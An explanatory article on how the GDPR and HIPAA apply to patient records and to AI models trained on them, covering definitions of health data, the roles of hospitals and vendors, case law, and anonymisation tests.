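# Health Data under the GDPR and HIPAA, and Models Trained on Patient Records

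## Patient records, trained models and the two laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) are the main laws that protect health information in the European Union and the United States, respectively. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. It governs all kinds of personal data and sets stricter rules for health data than for most other kinds. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996. Its privacy rules cover only health information held by the health care system and the firms that work for it. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU and now amends its own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*.

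Lawmakers wrote the GDPR and HIPAA with files and databases in mind. Hospitals and software companies now use patient records to train AI models. These models are hard to classify under the two laws because they are derived from patient records but don't contain a file for each patient.

### What a patient record contains

Staff and machines enter part of an electronic health record, including diagnoses, procedures, vital signs and laboratory results, in fixed formats. These include ICD-10, an international list of codes for diseases, and CPT, an American list of codes for procedures. Such entries need little or no conversion before training, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. One of its examples is Med-BERT, a model whose developers used the coded records of 28,490,650 patients.

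Doctors and nurses also write notes in ordinary prose. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that these notes hold information useful for prediction that the coded fields miss. For example, a code might record that a patient has a clotting disorder, and the note might add that it was discovered after a tooth extraction, that two drugs failed and that a brother has it too.

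The discharge summary is one such note. A clinician writes it after the patient has left hospital, and it covers the course of the stay, the treatments and procedures, and the plans for follow-up. *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction, used summaries from a research database in which long runs of underscores replace names and other identifiers, but the surrounding medical account remains.

Records include images as well, among them MRI scans and microscope slides of tissue, and developers train models on those too.

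### How a model learns from records

A text model is essentially a very large formula. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine which output it produces for a given input. Training means adjusting these weights.

Software first cuts the text of a record into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the opening tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then compares this forecast with what the clinician in fact wrote. Suppose a summary reads "discharged on warfarin" (a blood thinner), and the model, given the first two words, put the probability of "warfarin" at 0.02. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The software works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, and moves every weight a small step in the direction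 that reduces it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes

*w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the probability of "warfarin" rises to 0.03, the loss falls to about 3.5. The software repeats this across all the summaries, often several times over. Many developers start from a model that already handles general language and continue the training on medical text, a step they call fine-tuning.

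The method also works on coded events. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models that generate a patient's next medical event, such as a diagnosis, a drug order or a laboratory result. The developers used Cosmos, a pool of records run by the health software company Epic, and turned 115 billion events from 8.5 billion patient encounters into 151 billion tokens. The loss fell predictably as they enlarged the models and the dataset, and a lower loss was associated with better scores on clinical predictions. These results give developers a reason to ask for as many records as they can get.

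Once trained, the model runs from the file of weights alone and would still produce text even if a hospital deleted every record used in training. Comet's largest version has about 1 billion weights, or one for every 150 tokens in the dataset, so the file is not a copy of the records in any ordinary sense. However, it may retain details of some records, which researchers call memorisation.

### One hospital and 200,000 discharge summaries

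Suppose a hospital trains a text model on 200,000 of its discharge summaries to draft new ones, and a software company sells the model to other hospitals. One of the summaries is about a woman with a rare blood disorder.

Her summary may be the only one that describes this disorder, its odd test results and the treatment that finally worked. Thousands of others may describe pneumonia or heart failure, so adding or removing one of those changes the model's weights very little. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital's documentation model drafts the likely recent history of a woman with abnormal clotting results. The draft contains an unusual diagnostic path and drug regimen that may mirror those of one real patient in the training data. The case suggests that the risk to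 a patient with a rare disorder could be high even if the average risk across 200,000 people is low.

The company can install the model's weights on a hospital's computers, within the hospital's security systems. It can also keep the weights and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it can't control who probes or alters them.

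Law may apply at four points along the way.

| Point | What happens in the example | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the records | The hospital copies 200,000 summaries from its record system into a training set | Whether the hospital may reuse notes that clinicians wrote for patient care |
| Training | Software adjusts the weights after reading each summary | Whether the hospital, or a company working for it, may use the summaries for this purpose |
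| Holding or selling the weights | The company stores the file and supplies it to buyers | Whether the file itself counts as protected information about the patients |
| Producing outputs | A doctor at another hospital enters a prompt and the model drafts a note | Whether the draft reveals anything about a patient in the training set |

The hospital handles patient records when it gathers the discharge summaries and trains a model on them, and both laws have detailed rules for that. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, such as collection, storage, use, disclosure or erasure. HIPAA's rules cover the use of information inside an organisation and its disclosure to anyone outside. How the laws apply after training is less clear, because a buyer who installs the model's weights never receives a discharge summary.

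### Data in anyone's hands, or certain organisations

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to almost anyone who holds personal data, including hospitals, advertising firms and insurers. It covers all automated processing of such data, apart from purely household activity, police work and a few other fields. An organisation with an establishment in the EU must comply for the processing that belongs to that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. An organisation without one must comply when its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

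HIPAA instead binds certain organisations, for historical reasons. Congress wanted to make health insurance easier to obtain and keep, fight fraud, and cut administrative costs by moving the system to standard electronic transactions. Privacy was "to some extent a second-order policy priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000 and revised it in August 2002.

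The list of bodies that must comply with HIPAA still reflects those origins. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), lists health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another) and health care providers. A provider counts only if it sends health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. A clinic that takes cash and never files an electronic claim can therefore fall outside HIPAA, however sensitive its files. HHS guidance states that organisations that meet neither this definition nor the one for contractors do not have to comply. HHS (2002) gives employers, life insurers and welfare agencies as examples of bodies it has no authority to regulate through the rule.

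Suppose a letter with the blood disorder diagnosis reaches the patient's life insurer. In the EU, the insurer has duties under the GDPR from the moment it stores the letter, but in the United States HIPAA does not bind it, though other laws may. The Congressional Research Service explains that when a hospital lawfully passes protected information to any other body HIPAA does not cover, the Privacy Rule no longer applies to the information that body holds. An American lawyer therefore has to know who trained a model and who holds it before the contents of its weights become relevant.

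### Who plays which part

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital in the example is a controller because it decided to train a model and chose the summaries. If it hires the software company to run the training on its instructions, the company is a processor and the two need a written contract. The company can settle practical details, such as which software to use, without changing its role. The patient is the data subject.

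Selling the model complicates this. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) treat the roles as matters of fact, so a contract that labels the company a processor does not make it one. In one example, a marketing firm hired to advertise to a client's customers also uses the customer database to develop its own business. The firm becomes a controller for that added purpose and infringes the GDPR by going beyond the client's instructions. A software company that received the summaries to build a tool for one hospital and then used them to build a product for the whole market would be in much the same position.

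The hospital and the company may instead plan the commercial product together. If both help decide the purpose and the means, they are joint controllers, and the patient can exercise her rights against either. Tonekaboni and colleagues assign the roles similarly. In their scenarios, a company that trains a model and releases it to the public is a controller, while a vendor that helps a hospital fine-tune or host a model is a processor or a joint controller, depending on how much influence it has.

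Under HIPAA, the hospital is a covered entity, assuming that it bills insurers electronically as nearly all American hospitals do. A business associate is an outside party that handles protected health information (PHI, roughly health information that can identify a patient) for a covered entity, and the eCFR lists data analysis as one of the tasks covered. The software company is a business associate if it trains the model for the hospital and sees the summaries in the process. In that case, any subcontractor that stores the summaries for the company, such as a cloud provider, is also a business associate. The hospital must have a written contract with the company, and the company is also directly liable under parts of the rules.

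According to HHS, a software vendor is a hospital's business associate if it needs access to the hospital's PHI to provide its service. Merely selling software to the hospital is not enough. A company that hosts patient information on its own server has such access. The test applies to the hospitals that buy the model as well as to the one that trained it. If their doctors enter patients' charts into a model on the company's servers, the company becomes a business associate of each of those hospitals.

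The two sets of roles are similar but do not match exactly. The European Data Protection Board says that an outside consultant hired to fix a software bug, who might see personal data only incidentally, is not a processor. HHS, however, says that a software company that accesses patient information while troubleshooting is a business associate. Maintenance on the same model could therefore require a HIPAA contract in the United States but no processor agreement in the EU.

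### Who enforces the laws

Every EU member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, and a patient can complain to it free of charge. Under the GDPR, these authorities can demand information from the hospital and the company, inspect their equipment, ban the processing, order the erasure of data and impose fines. When processing crosses borders, the authority in the country of the company's main establishment takes the lead, and the other authorities concerned can object to its draft decision.

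The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) consists of the heads of the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It issues guidelines and opinions so that the authorities apply the law consistently, and it settles disputes between them with binding decisions. Regulators give weight to its general guidance, but courts may interpret the GDPR differently.

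In the United States, the Office for Civil Rights, part of HHS, interprets and enforces the Privacy Rule. HIPAA provides for civil fines, and the office refers possible crimes to the Department of Justice. The HITECH Act later added periodic audits.

### If the records were protected, is the model?

Neither law defines a trained model. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that both frameworks mainly address the direct collection, access and disclosure of data, and so offer limited guidance on information that leaks through a model's weights or outputs. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still faces questions about training itself, including how the Privacy Rule applies to research that reuses health data to train AI and whether the current requirements are appropriate.

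The central question is whether the legal protection of the 200,000 summaries extends to the model that the hospital made from them. The parties' roles also depend on the answer. Suppose the hospital's own staff do all the training and the company receives only the weights. If the weights are personal data, the company is a controller under the GDPR and has duties to a woman whose name it has never seen. If they are not, the company can store and copy the weights without the GDPR applying to them, and her claim would have to rest on what the model outputs. In the United States, the answer determines whether the hospital disclosed her health information when it handed over the weights, or only delivered software.

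## Which information counts as protected health data

Under the GDPR, data are health data if they reveal something about a person's health. HIPAA's definition also depends on who created or received the information and who holds it now. Hospital records meet both definitions. The definitions diverge for pharmacy orders, app logs and chat transcripts, which developers may also want for training, and for models' predictions about people.

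### The GDPR's definition

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person", including data on the provision of health care, "which reveal information about his or her health status". Recital 35, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the articles, extends this to past, current and future health. Its examples include a disease risk, a medical history and a number that a health service assigns to a patient. The data can come from any source, including doctors, hospitals, medical devices and laboratory tests.

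Article 4(13) of the GDPR defines genetic data separately from health data, as data on inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health, usually from the analysis of a biological sample. If the woman with the rare blood disorder had her DNA sequenced, the sequence would be genetic data and the resulting diagnosis would be health data. Article 9 protects both, so the distinction seldom changes the outcome.

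Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data. These are health data, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political views, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care and scientific research. Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data.

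The GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, so a hospital needs an exception as well as one of the ordinary legal bases that every controller needs. An online shoe shop usually needs only the legal basis. A wider definition of health data brings more organisations under the ban.

### How the Court of Justice widened it

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the GDPR for national courts. In August 2022 it decided *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. That name is not sensitive in itself, but alongside the declarant's name it lets a reader infer the sexual orientation of both people.

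The dispute was over the wording of Article 9(1), which covers data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The judges declined to read the health category more narrowly, although "concerning" seems to require a closer link than "revealing", which easily includes indirect clues. They pointed out that Article 4(15) itself defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" health status, and that the law would lose much of its effect if it did not cover indirect disclosures. Article 9 therefore covers data from which someone can work out a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction.

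In *ND v DR* (C-21/23, 2024), better known as *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy involved, the CJEU held that a customer's name, delivery address and order details are health data when the customer buys pharmacy-only medicines online. The Court reasoned that the order links a person to a medicine and its uses, even if the medicine needs no prescription. The pharmacy's owner had sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon since 2017. A rival pharmacist sued under German unfair competition law, arguing that the owner needed customers' consent to process data about their health.

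One objection was that customers may be buying for somebody else. The Court answered that some probability that the customer is the one who needs the product is enough, and that the order may also reveal the health of another identifiable person, such as the relative who receives the parcel. It also does not matter whether the inference is correct or whether the seller wanted to learn about anyone's health. By the same logic, if the woman's discharge summary mentions that her brother has the blood disorder too, that sentence is health data about him, provided he is identifiable.

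Even when data concern health, an exception may allow their processing. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), online sales of pharmacy-only medicines require the customer's explicit consent. But in the judgment itself, the court also mentions the exception for health care based on law or on a contract with a health professional.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023) arose after Germany's competition authority objected to Meta collecting data on Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linking the data to their accounts. The CJEU said that a visit alone may reveal sensitive information, even if the user types nothing, but left it to the German court to check whether these data did so. It also said that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate sensitive items from ordinary ones at the time of collection,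 the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set if it contains at least one sensitive item and no exception covers it.

If a company trains a general model on forum posts or customer chats, a single post about a named person's miscarriage could bring the whole batch under Article 9. The rule applies at the time of collection, so filtering out medical posts a week later may be too late to make the collection lawful. This changes little for the hospital, whose 200,000 summaries are all health data anyway.

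### Does everything become health data?

Critics argue that this leaves almost nothing outside the category. An order for gluten-free bread might suggest coeliac disease, and a regular taxi ride might end at a dialysis clinic. *What is in a name?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, argues that the Court could have interpreted "concerning" more narrowly in the Lithuanian case, because the names Max, Alex and Pat are combinations of letters that do not themselves concern anybody's sexual orientation.

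Before the Court ruled in *Lindenapotheke*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges an independent, non-binding opinion, which concluded that orders for non-prescription medicines support only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. The Court took a broader view of health data, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* reports. The scholarly commentary *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* raises the question of what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data still has. If companies must ask for explicit consent to process trivial data, people will probably click through the requests without reading them, including the few that matter.

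Defenders of the broad reading reply that a narrower test would require a distinction nobody can make. JD Supra quotes Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who doubted in the Meta case whether it is relevant, or always possible, to distinguish being interested in a subject from belonging to a protected category. Someone who reads about HIV treatment may have HIV, be a nurse or just be curious. A company that labels all three HIV-positive can harm each of them, which is a good reason for the Court to disregard whether the label is accurate.

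Defenders can also point to the law's exceptions, which allow a pharmacist to fill orders. This argument works well for pharmacies and hospitals, but it is weaker for a supermarket or a chatbot company, which cannot use a health care exception and may have only explicit consent to rely on.

There is probably some lower limit on what counts as health data. CEE Legal Matters' *Processing of special categories of personal data in the pharmaceutical industry* interprets *Lindenapotheke* to mean that the answer depends on context and on whether someone can draw reliable conclusions about a person's health. "Reliable" seems too strong, because the Court accepted inferences that are only probable and disregarded whether they are accurate. But the Court did rely on medicines having known therapeutic uses, unlike bread, so a specific link between the item and a health condition may be necessary. It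 is still unclear how probable the inference has to be, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the threshold is low.

In November 2025, the European Commission considered narrowing the definition. Leaked drafts of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have limited the stricter protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025). Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that data about visits to a health clinic would no longer have counted.

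The Commission dropped the idea before it published the official proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quoted Anu Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, as "quite relieved". The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Their position adds safeguards to a proposed exception that would allow the use of sensitive data in AI development, and Parliament had not yet settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Until the member states and Parliament agree on a text, the Court's broad reading still applies.

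### Protected health information, step by step

HIPAA's definition has three layers, each narrower than the one before. The eCFR sets them out in section 160.103:

1. *Health information* is any information, spoken or recorded, that relates to a person's past, present or future health, to the provision of health care, or to payment for it. A health care provider, health plan, clearinghouse, public health authority, employer, life insurer, school or university must have created or received it.
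2. *Individually identifiable health information* must also identify the person, or give a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. The list of sources is shorter here: only providers, health plans, employers and clearinghouses count.
3. *Protected health information* (PHI) is identifiable health information in any form or medium, with four exclusions. These are education records under the federal student privacy law, certain treatment records of adult students, employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer, and information about anyone who died more than 50 years ago.

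HIPAA is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it protects health information for 50 years after a person's death. The GDPR protects only living people, although member states may legislate for the dead. Some of the 200,000 patients will have died since their discharge. Their summaries remain PHI for those 50 years, but in the EU the GDPR would no longer cover them unless they also reveal something about a living person, such as a relative with the same inherited disorder.

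HIPAA also does not require the information to reveal a diagnosis. A bill from a haematologist is PHI because it relates to payment for care. Health information includes genetic information, which covers illnesses in the patient's family. The sentence about the brother is therefore genetic information about the woman under HIPAA, and the GDPR also treats it as data about him.

HIPAA's definition of protected health information (PHI) is limited mainly by where the information comes from and who holds it. If a hospital receptionist is also a patient there, the diagnosis in her patient chart is PHI, but the same diagnosis on a sick-leave form in her personnel file is an employment record, which the definition excludes. If she types the diagnosis into a diet app she chose herself, HIPAA does not cover the app's copy. When she emails a printout from the app to her haematologist at the hospital,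 the hospital's copy becomes PHI, but HIPAA still does not cover the app's copy. In the EU, the chart, the form, the app's log and the hospital's printout would all contain health data.

A developer can therefore buy the same sentence from two sellers but need a HIPAA contract with only one. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing amount of health data falls outside the Privacy Rule, partly because it comes from wearable devices, and lists the rule's scope among the questions before Congress.

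### Stricter rules for some conditions

The Privacy Rule generally treats all PHI the same way. Even genetic information gets no extra protection, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule's only exception is psychotherapy notes.

The HIPAA regulations define psychotherapy notes as a mental health professional's notes on the content of a counselling session, provided that the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record. Prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms or progress do not count. The hospital needs the patient's written authorisation for most uses of the notes. One exception lets a hospital use them in its own programmes to teach counselling to students and practitioners, but a developer can't rely on it to train a model. A discharge summary that mentions severe depression and a new antidepressant is ordinary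 PHI.

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records of treatment for drug or alcohol problems. It applies to federally assisted programmes that "hold [themselves] out as providing" diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use, as the law firm Manatt's *Time to Update Your Notice of Privacy Practices* quotes the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it also binds these programmes' contractors and other lawful holders of the records, including many organisations covered by HIPAA. In a general hospital, a dedicated addiction unit usually qualifies as a programme, but an emergency department that treats an overdose usually does not.

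42 CFR Part 2 exists because people may avoid treatment for drug or alcohol use if they fear that the police or an employer will find out. Treatment programmes generally need the patient's consent to share records, and nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without consent or a court order. HHS changed the regulation in 2024 to bring it closer to HIPAA, but kept the limits on using records in legal proceedings. A patient can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and a hospital that receives records under that consent may mostly handle them under HIPAA's rules.

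Organisations had to comply with the new version by 16 February 2026. On that date the Office for Civil Rights also began to enforce Part 2, with penalties that match HIPAA's. HHS described this as the first civil enforcement of these protections. Hospitals that only receive Part 2 records also had to update their privacy notices, as the law firm Fenwick explains. By April the office was receiving complaints and breach reports about these records and expected to take enforcement action soon, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026).

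The training set of the hospital in the example can therefore contain records covered by two sets of rules. If 3,000 of the 200,000 summaries came from its addiction unit, the hospital has to find them and check the patients' consents before treating those summaries like the rest.

Reproductive health care briefly had special rules too. In April 2024 HHS prohibited hospitals and insurers from disclosing PHI to help someone investigate or punish a person for lawful reproductive care, such as an abortion. Police, courts and certain others who requested records potentially related to reproductive care had to sign a statement that the request was not for that purpose. In June 2025, in *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*, a federal district court in Texas vacated most of the rule nationwide, holding that HHS had exceeded its powers.

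In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the HIPAA rule on reproductive health care as vacated. The eCFR can mislead readers because in July 2026 it still printed the rule's definition of "reproductive health care". HIPAA now gives abortion records the same protection as other PHI, although some states protect them further.

### American rules for data outside HIPAA

Companies not covered by HIPAA must still follow general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and HHS reminds organisations that share consumer health information not to make deceptive statements about it. An app outside HIPAA still breaks the law if it promises to keep data about its users' symptoms private and then sells that data.

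The FTC also enforces the 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. These are electronic records of a person's health information that can draw on several sources and that the person, or someone acting mainly for her, manages and controls. The FTC's amendments, in force since July 2024, clarify that the rule covers many health apps. An app meets the several-sources requirement if it can take data from both its user and her smartwatch, even if she never connects the watch.

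Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, a breach includes a disclosure that the user did not authorise, as well as a theft by hackers. In 2023 the FTC brought its first case under the rule against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others for advertising. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. After a breach, a company must notify the people affected within 60 days, and must also tell the FTC and sometimes the media. The rule mainly requires companies to report breaches, and does not set out when they may use health data to train a model.

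Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, has applied to most companies since 31 March 2024. It protects personal information that "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status", a definition closer to the GDPR's than to HIPAA's. It covers Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in the state, but not people acting as employees.

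A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the consumer asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, whereas HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The Act exempts PHI and Part 2 records, so it does not cover the hospital's discharge summaries, but it can cover the diet app's copy of the same diagnosis.

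### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of information, assuming in each case that the person is identifiable.

| Information | Health data under the GDPR? | PHI under HIPAA? | Other US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's discharge summary | Yes | Yes, with the hospital or its business associate | Part 2 if it comes from an addiction programme |
| An online pharmacy order | Yes, with or without a prescription | Yes for a prescription at a pharmacy that bills insurers electronically; doubtful for other medicines | Washington's Act if the order is not PHI |
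| A fitness app's log | Usually, if it holds heart rate, weight or sleep over time; doubtful for one step count | No, unless a hospital or health plan provides the app | FTC rule if the app can draw on several sources; Washington's Act |
| A symptom typed into a chatbot | Yes, including another person's symptom | No for a consumer chatbot; yes if a hospital offers it to patients | Washington's Act; possibly the FTC rule |
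| A depression risk score computed by a model | Yes, even if the score is wrong | Yes if a hospital computes it; no if a social network does | Washington's Act, which covers inferences by machine learning |

It is unclear whether HIPAA protects a pharmacy's record of a customer who buys an allergy tablet without a prescription. HIPAA's definition of health care includes the sale of a drug "in accordance with a prescription" and doesn't mention other drug sales. But its list of examples is not exhaustive, so the record might still be protected health information.

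In 2015, before the GDPR, the European data protection authorities considered that an app does not process health data if it only counts the steps of a single walk and can't combine the count with anything else. But a fitness log with months of records can show that someone has stopped exercising or sleeps badly. After *Lindenapotheke*, a company would struggle to argue that such a log reveals nothing about health.

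For chatbots, the rule on mixed data matters most. In one conversation, a user may ask for a recipe, a holiday plan and an explanation of the blood in her urine. If the company stores the conversation as a single block and can't separate the question about her symptom when it collects the text, Article 9 of the GDPR also covers the recipe request. In the United States, her question about the symptom is PHI under HIPAA if she asks it through her hospital's patient portal and the hospital's contractor runs the chatbot.

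The depression score differs from the other cases because no one had recorded it before the model produced it. This makes no difference under HIPAA, since the definition covers information that a provider creates, and a hospital's score relates to the patient's present or future mental health. Under the GDPR, recital 35 mentions disease risk and the Court treats accuracy as irrelevant, which both suggest that the score is health data. A social network can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its score was a guess or that it only wanted to choose advertisements.

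The posts from which the network computed the score are harder to classify. Under *Lindenapotheke*, data count as health data if someone could deduce a person's health status from them. In the cases so far, an ordinary reader could make the deduction from a partner's name or a medicine's known uses. A model might detect depression from typing speed or the hours someone is online, where a human reader would see nothing. The Court has not decided whether deductions that only a model can make count. If they do, ordinary data will become health data as models improve, even when the company holding the data never runs such a model. Washington's Act uses a narrower test for inferences, covering non-health data when a company actually processes them to link a consumer with a health condition.

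## When a patient record stops being protected

A hospital can take patient records outside both laws by making the patients hard enough to identify, but each law has a different test. Under the GDPR, a record stays protected as long as someone could realistically identify the patient, whatever details the hospital has removed. Under HIPAA, the hospital can either remove a fixed list of details or get an expert's opinion that the risk of identification is very small. A record can therefore lose its protection in the United States but still be protected in the EU.

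### Who counts as identifiable

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which Recital 26 describes as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether a patient is identifiable, a hospital has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. If a hospital replaces names with codes, the records are still protected if someone could use additional information to trace the codes back to the patients.

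The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board adopted on 7 July 2026, split the test into two questions. The first is whether the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A discharge summary relates to the patient through its content. Taxi location data that a firm collects to plan routes can relate to the drivers through its effect, because it shows when they take breaks.

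The second question is whether someone could identify that person. A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog, and the combination identifies that person among the people on the street.

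*Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-582/14, 2016) is the leading case on which means of identification count. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The addresses changed with each connection, and only a visitor's internet provider knew who had used a given address at a given moment. The CJEU held that an address could be personal data for the website's operator if the operator had a legal way to get the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

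### The same data, two holders

*Breyer* could be read in two ways. Under the absolute approach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), data are personal for everyone if any third party could re-identify them, however unlikely that is. Under the relative approach, data are personal only for a holder who could realistically re-identify them. The CJEU confirmed the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) on 4 September 2025.

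The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), describes a dispute that followed the resolution of Banco Popular Español in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced the respondents' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and some respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who found that the SRB should have told them about the firm.

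The General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the SRB in 2023. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data*, the court held that the EDPS had to look at identifiability from Deloitte's position, and Deloitte had no realistic or lawful means of re-identifying anyone. The CJEU set that judgment aside but agreed that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that their status depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned.

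The SRB was wrong about its own duty. When an organisation collects people's data, it has to tell them who will receive it. The SRB knew who had written each comment when it collected the comments, so it had to tell those people that Deloitte would receive them, even though Deloitte could not later identify the writers.

Suppose the hospital replaces the names in its 200,000 summaries with codes, keeps the key and sends the coded summaries to a research institute. The summaries remain personal data for the hospital, which also has to tell patients about the institute. They may be anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. This will often be harder to show than it was for Deloitte, because a discharge summary contains many clues to a patient's identity besides the name.

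### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The draft would replace a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. According to Sidley, much of the text of such drafts typically survives consultation.

The EDPB's draft begins with the question of who the data are meant to be anonymous to. In one example, a hospital sends an independent institute excerpts from patient records. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, the institute decides what to study and how, and the data never return to the hospital. The EDPB concludes that the institute should assess from its own perspective whether the excerpts are anonymous.

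If a software company trains a model on the hospital's instructions, it is a processor, and the summaries are personal data for it whenever the hospital can identify the patients, even if the company's engineers could never identify anyone. Otherwise a hospital could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work. If the institute is likely to pass the summaries to a recipient that may be able to identify the patients, they are personal data for that recipient and, indirectly, for the institute.

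Depending on the circumstances, the people who might try to identify a patient include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB assumes that people generally obey a legal ban on re-identification, but evidence of weak enforcement or past breaches can rebut this assumption. It gives less weight to a contractual ban, which the parties can change or ignore, and accepts it only as a complement to technical measures. It also cautions against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone.

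#### Two ways to run the assessment

A hospital can use a contextual or a simplified approach to decide whether data are anonymous. Under the contextual approach, it works out who could get the data and what each person could realistically do with them. This follows the legal standard most closely, but the hospital may overlook something a person could do and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous.

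Under the simplified approach, the hospital ignores these differences and assumes that somebody can use any technique or extra source of information that exists. It may then treat some data as personal when they are legally anonymous for the actual recipient. The hospital can also start with the simplified approach and then examine more closely only the attacks that turn out to be possible in theory.

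#### Three criteria

Both approaches use the same three criteria.

- **No Record Isolation.** No record contains a combination of values that only one person has. A record here means everything in the data known to be about the same individual, so five admissions of one patient form a single record if they share a code.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can link a record to another record, in a different dataset, that certainly or very probably concerns the same person. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) points out that a hospital needs to know what other datasets exist to test this.
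- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data and could not come from general knowledge or from facts about the wider population.

Medical research exists to support conclusions about patients, so applying the last criterion requires a way to tell general knowledge from information leaked from a patient's record. Let *D* be the original records, *D′* the same records without one patient's, and *A* the anonymisation process, so that the hospital would release *A*(*D*). The EDPB proposes comparing *A*(*D*) with *A*(*D′*). If a reader can draw the same conclusion about the patient from *A*(*D′*), it doesn't depend on her record, but if it can be drawn only from *A*(*D*), the released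 data relate to her.

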